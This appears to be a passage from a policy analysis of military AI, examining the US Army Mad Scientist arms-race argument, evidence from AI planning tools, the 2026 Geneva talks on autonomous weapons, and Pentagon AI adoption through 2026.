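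The conference ended on 21 November with a pledge to hold more talks and develop new rules within two years. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The compromise left open whether the rules will be binding. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the outcome "disappointing" but said it "could have been much worse". A gloomier Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), said the effort had "run aground".

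The pledge places no new limit on what any army may build now. Even a binding text's effect would depend heavily on how the experts define an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon's definition would probably cover Bailey's gun with its marked zone, but Bailey's own would not. Neither definition would clearly cover targeting software that produces a list of targets for a human to approve in seconds.

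## The arms-race argument for US adoption

Much of the Mad Scientist material treats Chinese and Russian work on AI as a reason for the US Army to adopt AI quickly. The argument is that AI lets an army decide faster than people can on their own, and that the army that decides faster wins. China and Russia, on this view, will adopt AI whatever the United States does, so American restraint would mean defeat. Several contributors make parts of this argument, and some parts have much better support than others.

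### Where the argument comes from

Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, supplied the argument's slogan. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes him as a driving force behind the "third offset", a strategy for keeping American conventional forces superior. The draft agenda for the Army Mad Scientist Initiative's *Mad Scientist Conference* (2019), held in Austin that April, lists his talk as "AI and Future Warfare". At the conference he called this an "Own the Night Moment for the United States Army", according to an editor's note that USC ICT (2023), a Pentagon-sponsored research institute, reproduced from the podcast. The phrase alludes to night-vision equipment, which let American soldiers fight in the dark against enemies who could not see. The editors concluded that the Army must "rapidly incorporate AI across the force".

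The same note quotes James Mancillas, who wrote a post for the blog on bringing AI into military operations. He saw AI as a way of "overcoming limits in human cognitive abilities". Sensors now produce more reports than a staff can read, so a machine that sorts them might show a commander what matters while there is still time to act. Lieutenant General Milford Beagle (2025) started from a similar premise in *Faster Wars, Smarter Minds*, which opens with a line from the retired colonel John Antal, "The speed of warfare is outpacing human cognition." Antal is another proclaimed Mad Scientist, so the quotation is not quite independent support.

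Ben Van Roo runs Yurts, which supplies generative AI to the Pentagon. In their notes to The Convergence's *Generative AI* (2025), the hosts report his idea that soldiers could question a "digital subject matter expert" in plain language. It would be trained on TRADOC's manuals and intelligence about foreign forces. Generative AI could also shorten the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a standard military model of decision-making.

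Jonathan Pan, a former infantry officer who spent 15 years in video games and technology, runs Exia Labs, which makes planning software for Army brigades. In The Convergence's *Data to Dominance* (2025), he argued that software could speed up Army planning and so help give the Army decision advantage. The editors introduced him with a passage from the website War on the Rocks predicting that moving first on AI agents would be "overwhelmingly decisive at every level of warfare".

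### How much time AI saves

Pan gave the most concrete evidence. He had attended two brigade staff exercises, each about four days long. Officers usually spent the first day on mission analysis, which involves reading orders and other documents, working out what the task requires and briefing the commander. Pan said his company's product could produce that briefing in 15 minutes.

The 15 minutes should therefore be compared with one day, not four. Officers must also check and correct the machine's draft, and Pan did not say how long that takes. The exercise was also meant to train the staff and give them a shared understanding of the problem. Officers who receive a finished briefing may know less about the problem than officers who wrote one.

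Staff need to check the output of these tools because they make things up. A host of the August 2025 episode said the Mad Scientist team had often asked AI tools for an analysis with sources, only to find that the sources didn't exist. The host added that the tools were "very confident" about their mistakes. Models have improved since then, but a staff officer still needs to be able to spot the remaining errors. The notes to an earlier episode of The Convergence described Billy Barry's AI wargame as free from "hallucinations", but gave no test results.

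Some of the Army's delays come from failed communications and inconsistent data rather than slow thinking. Even in training, Pan had seen battalion commanders drive to another command post for information because their communications had failed, and a language model can't analyse reports it doesn't receive. Units also reported their supplies in spreadsheets with different columns, so higher headquarters struggled to combine them.

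A faster decision is also not necessarily a better one. The Army's planning process produces "courses of action", the options a commander chooses from, and Pan said the Army has no objective standard for a good one. He proposed building one from the records of its combat training centres, where many units make decisions and trainers track the results. Human judges would rate the options first, and AI models could help once there was enough data. Pan's claim about speed has some support, but nobody can show that AI improves the decisions until such a standard exists.

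Pan has a commercial interest in AI planning, and Van Roo has one in claiming that the government lacks what a large venture-backed software company can offer. That makes Pan's admissions more persuasive than his sales figures. He said language models were poor at devising courses of action, though that may no longer be true. He also said Exia had been wrong to try to automate whole plans, because officers wouldn't use a plan they didn't understand if lives depended on it. The company switched to tools that show the source of each piece of information, down to the page of a field manual, and let people approve each step.

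AI could also add to the mental load that Mancillas hoped it would relieve. AUSA's *Commanders Could be Overwhelmed by AI* quotes a warning that AI might "create new cognitive burdens" because its results can be confusing or unexpected. The suggested remedy was to test the whole staff using the software, rather than the software alone, which could show whether it gives the commander more or less to think about.

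### Whether the faster side wins

In Axios' *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021), Work predicted a "decisive advantage" for the side with the best algorithms. The article describes a contest in which younger officers with AI did better than a more experienced group. This is evidence that AI can make up for inexperience, but we can learn little from one contest about how much speed matters in a war.

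Speed matters when a missile is minutes away, but less when fuel and ammunition will take three days to arrive whatever headquarters decides. A quick decision based on a false belief can also be worse than a slow one. If Chinese analysts are right that Russia misjudged Ukrainian resistance in 2022, faster planning would not have saved the invasion.

Axios warned that a conflict fought at the speed of AI could spin out of control, and that commanders might not be free to reject a machine's advice if rejecting it took too long. Work's answer was to train officers to combine the strengths of people and machines. Training would help officers judge the advice, but it would not give them more time to do so.

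The claim that the first mover wins decisively also conflicts with Van Roo's account. He described a "very tight timeline of advantage", because competitors use each new model to improve their own. American soldiers had the advantage in night fighting only while their enemies lacked night-vision equipment. If rivals can copy an AI advance within months, the gain from being first may be brief, unless a war begins during those months. An army may gain a more durable advantage by learning to use the models well, which is a reason to start practising early but not to skip tests.

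### Would China and Russia do it anyway?

The prediction that rivals will adopt AI is sound, at least for planning and simulation. The PLA has been testing planning tools, and Pan said it invests heavily in AI for wargames. It has fought no large war for decades, so simulation is one of the few ways it can practise. Pan described a national competition in which students at China's best universities work out how to invade Taiwan. His evidence of Chinese talent was weaker, because the researchers with Chinese names he pointed to had been hired by Meta, an American company.

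Russia makes the argument more urgent. In a CSIS analysis, Bondar and Mande report that Ukraine and Russia already field software that coordinates drones and directs force, and they want the United States to catch up.

The claim that rivals would do the same "whatever the United States does" is much harder to support. Triolo (2024) argues in *U.S., China Locked in AI Arms Race Where There are No Winners* that American export controls on advanced chips, meant to slow China down, have pushed Beijing to speed up its drive for self-sufficiency. He adds that the belief that AI offers a decisive military advantage itself fuels the competition, although the wider effects remain uncertain. If he is right, Chinese policy responds to American policy, but that doesn't mean China would slow down if the United States did.

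Each side's response can prompt the other to do more, even if neither government wants a race. Suppose American officers read a PLA article about machines replacing soldiers and start a programme to counter it. PLA analysts, whom Xi has told to plan for the worst, take the programme as proof that the Americans are about to pull ahead. They ask for more money, and their new project appears in the next American threat briefing. Each side now has better evidence of danger than it had at the start, partly because of its own actions.

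The arms-race argument assumes, without showing it, that each government would prefer to build autonomous weapons even if the other held back. If that is true, promises are useless and the argument for hurrying is strong. But if both would hold back given good evidence that the other was doing so, the obstacle is mistrust, and inspection could help.

### The claim of ethical asymmetry

The August 2025 episode of The Convergence added a moral element to the argument. It described an "asymmetry in ethics" between the United States, whose values require oversight of lethal force, and adversaries "racing ahead" with military AI. As evidence, it cited PLA thinkers' hopes of leapfrogging the United States and Vladimir Putin's statement that the leader in AI "will become the ruler of the world".

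Both show ambition, but neither shows that China or Russia accepts fewer moral limits. An American strategist could want to lead the world in AI without having low moral standards. A better test would compare what each country's rules forbid and what its forces do in practice. The rules differ less than the editors imply, since US policy does not ban autonomous weapons and the United States joined Russia at Geneva in opposing a quick move to binding rules. Even so, the two countries' forces may well behave differently.

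The guest, Mark Bailey, agreed that some countries may give less moral weight to the same things, but added that Americans might also miss risks that others see.

Even if the asymmetry were real, it would not always favour the less scrupulous side. Moral limits put a military at a disadvantage only where they rule out something that works, and tests that stop a weapon from hitting civilians can also stop it from hitting friendly troops or wasting ammunition on decoys.

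### From planning tools to weapons

Most of the evidence so far concerns software that reads documents, answers questions and drafts briefings. The Army Mad Scientist Initiative collected ideas on AI from about 115 participants and drew attention to such uses. Its summary describes AI's potential as "much broader" than lethal autonomy. But the editors' note on Bailey starts with the general AI race and then turns to a Congressional Research Service passage, which reports that some leaders believe the United States "may be compelled" to build lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

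The case for planning tools does not justify those weapons. An officer can correct a bad briefing before anyone acts on it, but no one can undo a strike that has hit the wrong people. Planning tools also save staff time, so they would be worth having even if China and Russia had no AI.

The better argument for autonomous weapons starts with fragile radio links, which hampered Russia's ground robot in Syria. If an enemy jams the signal, a drone that can finish its attack alone has an obvious advantage. An army facing hundreds of drones at once may also have too few operators to control its defences by hand. These arguments support particular weapons in particular conditions, and the Army could test them without assuming that faster decisions are always better.

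In practice the boundary is easy to cross gradually. A tool first used to sort reports may end up ranking targets, and each step along the way can look like a small gain in speed. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes a spectrum that runs from tools for detecting patterns to ever greater autonomy. The hosts' notes on Van Roo's interview list answering soldiers' questions and, in the next point, accelerating "the kill chain itself", which shows how close the two uses can be. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said at a government symposium that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. He told the newspaper that someone would always be accountable for what the technology did.

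### Bailey on competition and treaties

Bailey thought much of the arms-race account was accurate but disliked its consequences. He called global competition a "perverse incentive" to put AI into potentially catastrophic systems. He expected adversaries to do so and feared that the United States would follow, saying, "I don't want to see that happening."

He preferred a treaty modelled loosely on those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but he doubted that countries would agree to one. He also thought AI would be harder to police than nuclear weapons, because anyone with enough money can rent computing power and train a model, while nobody can buy uranium yellowcake on the street. Inspectors might watch large data centres or certain advanced chips. That could limit the training of the biggest models, though it would probably miss a small targeting program running on a drone.

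Bailey recommended that the Army start with low-risk uses of AI, which would bring some of the benefits of speed and teach soldiers what AI gets wrong. He compared AI to a calculator, which is little use to someone who knows no arithmetic. Similarly, an analyst who doesn't know the subject cannot tell when an AI's answer is fabricated.

He also wanted to change how the Pentagon buys AI. The usual process moves a technology through stages of readiness from the laboratory to the field and assumes it will perform predictably. One of his students had designed an alternative that assesses whether people can explain a system and whether it acts as intended. Under it, a system could move back to an earlier stage if the setting changed. For example, software that had passed its tests in a desert might have to repeat some of them before the Army used it in a city. This would slow some projects, but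 it would catch a weakness that a single approval before fielding can miss.

A host said he had meant to ask whether American choices should change if an adversary had fully autonomous weapons and "definitive overmatch", or clear superiority. He thought Bailey had already covered this, so he asked which groups were working on treaties instead. Bailey named CSET among others and said he hoped policymakers would listen.

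Bailey's moral objection suggests that he would still oppose letting machines choose whom to kill, but he did not say what the Army should do about the losing position. Instead of copying the weapon, the Army might be able to jam the enemy's sensors, destroy the launchers or build defences that shoot only at machines. If none of those worked, Bailey would have to accept a risk of defeat or qualify his objection.

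### American adoption since 2025

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI. An official said the following month that it had attracted more than 800,000 users, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. That figure doesn't measure whether the platform improved their work. Helping staff with routine tasks is close to what Bailey and Van Roo recommended.

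The strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026 has wider aims. His department, which now calls itself the Department of War, titled the memorandum "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). Shephard Media's *US pledges to become "AI-first warfighting force"* describes one of the strategy's projects, Swarm Forge, which pairs combat units with technology developers to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI.

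Congress has acted on part of Bailey's concern about testing and buying. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, along with guidelines for buying future ones, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A common assessment would make products such as Pan's and Van Roo's easier to compare. It would help less with Bailey's worry about changing conditions unless the Pentagon repeated it.

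The Pentagon has also put most of its unmanned systems under one manager. That official's portfolio includes all autonomous ground vehicles and the software for autonomy and swarming, Breaking Defense (2026) reported in July. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* also puts the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an existing Pentagon office, under the manager. A month earlier, in a letter about the autonomous weapons directive, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) had asked the Pentagon whether that group had any staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm.

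A larger reorganisation may follow. The Cipher Brief describes a transition to a unified command for autonomy and links it to the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027. It argues for the change with the familiar warning that the "window for this transformation is closing". A single command would not by itself change who must approve an autonomous weapon, because the Pentagon's directive sets that.
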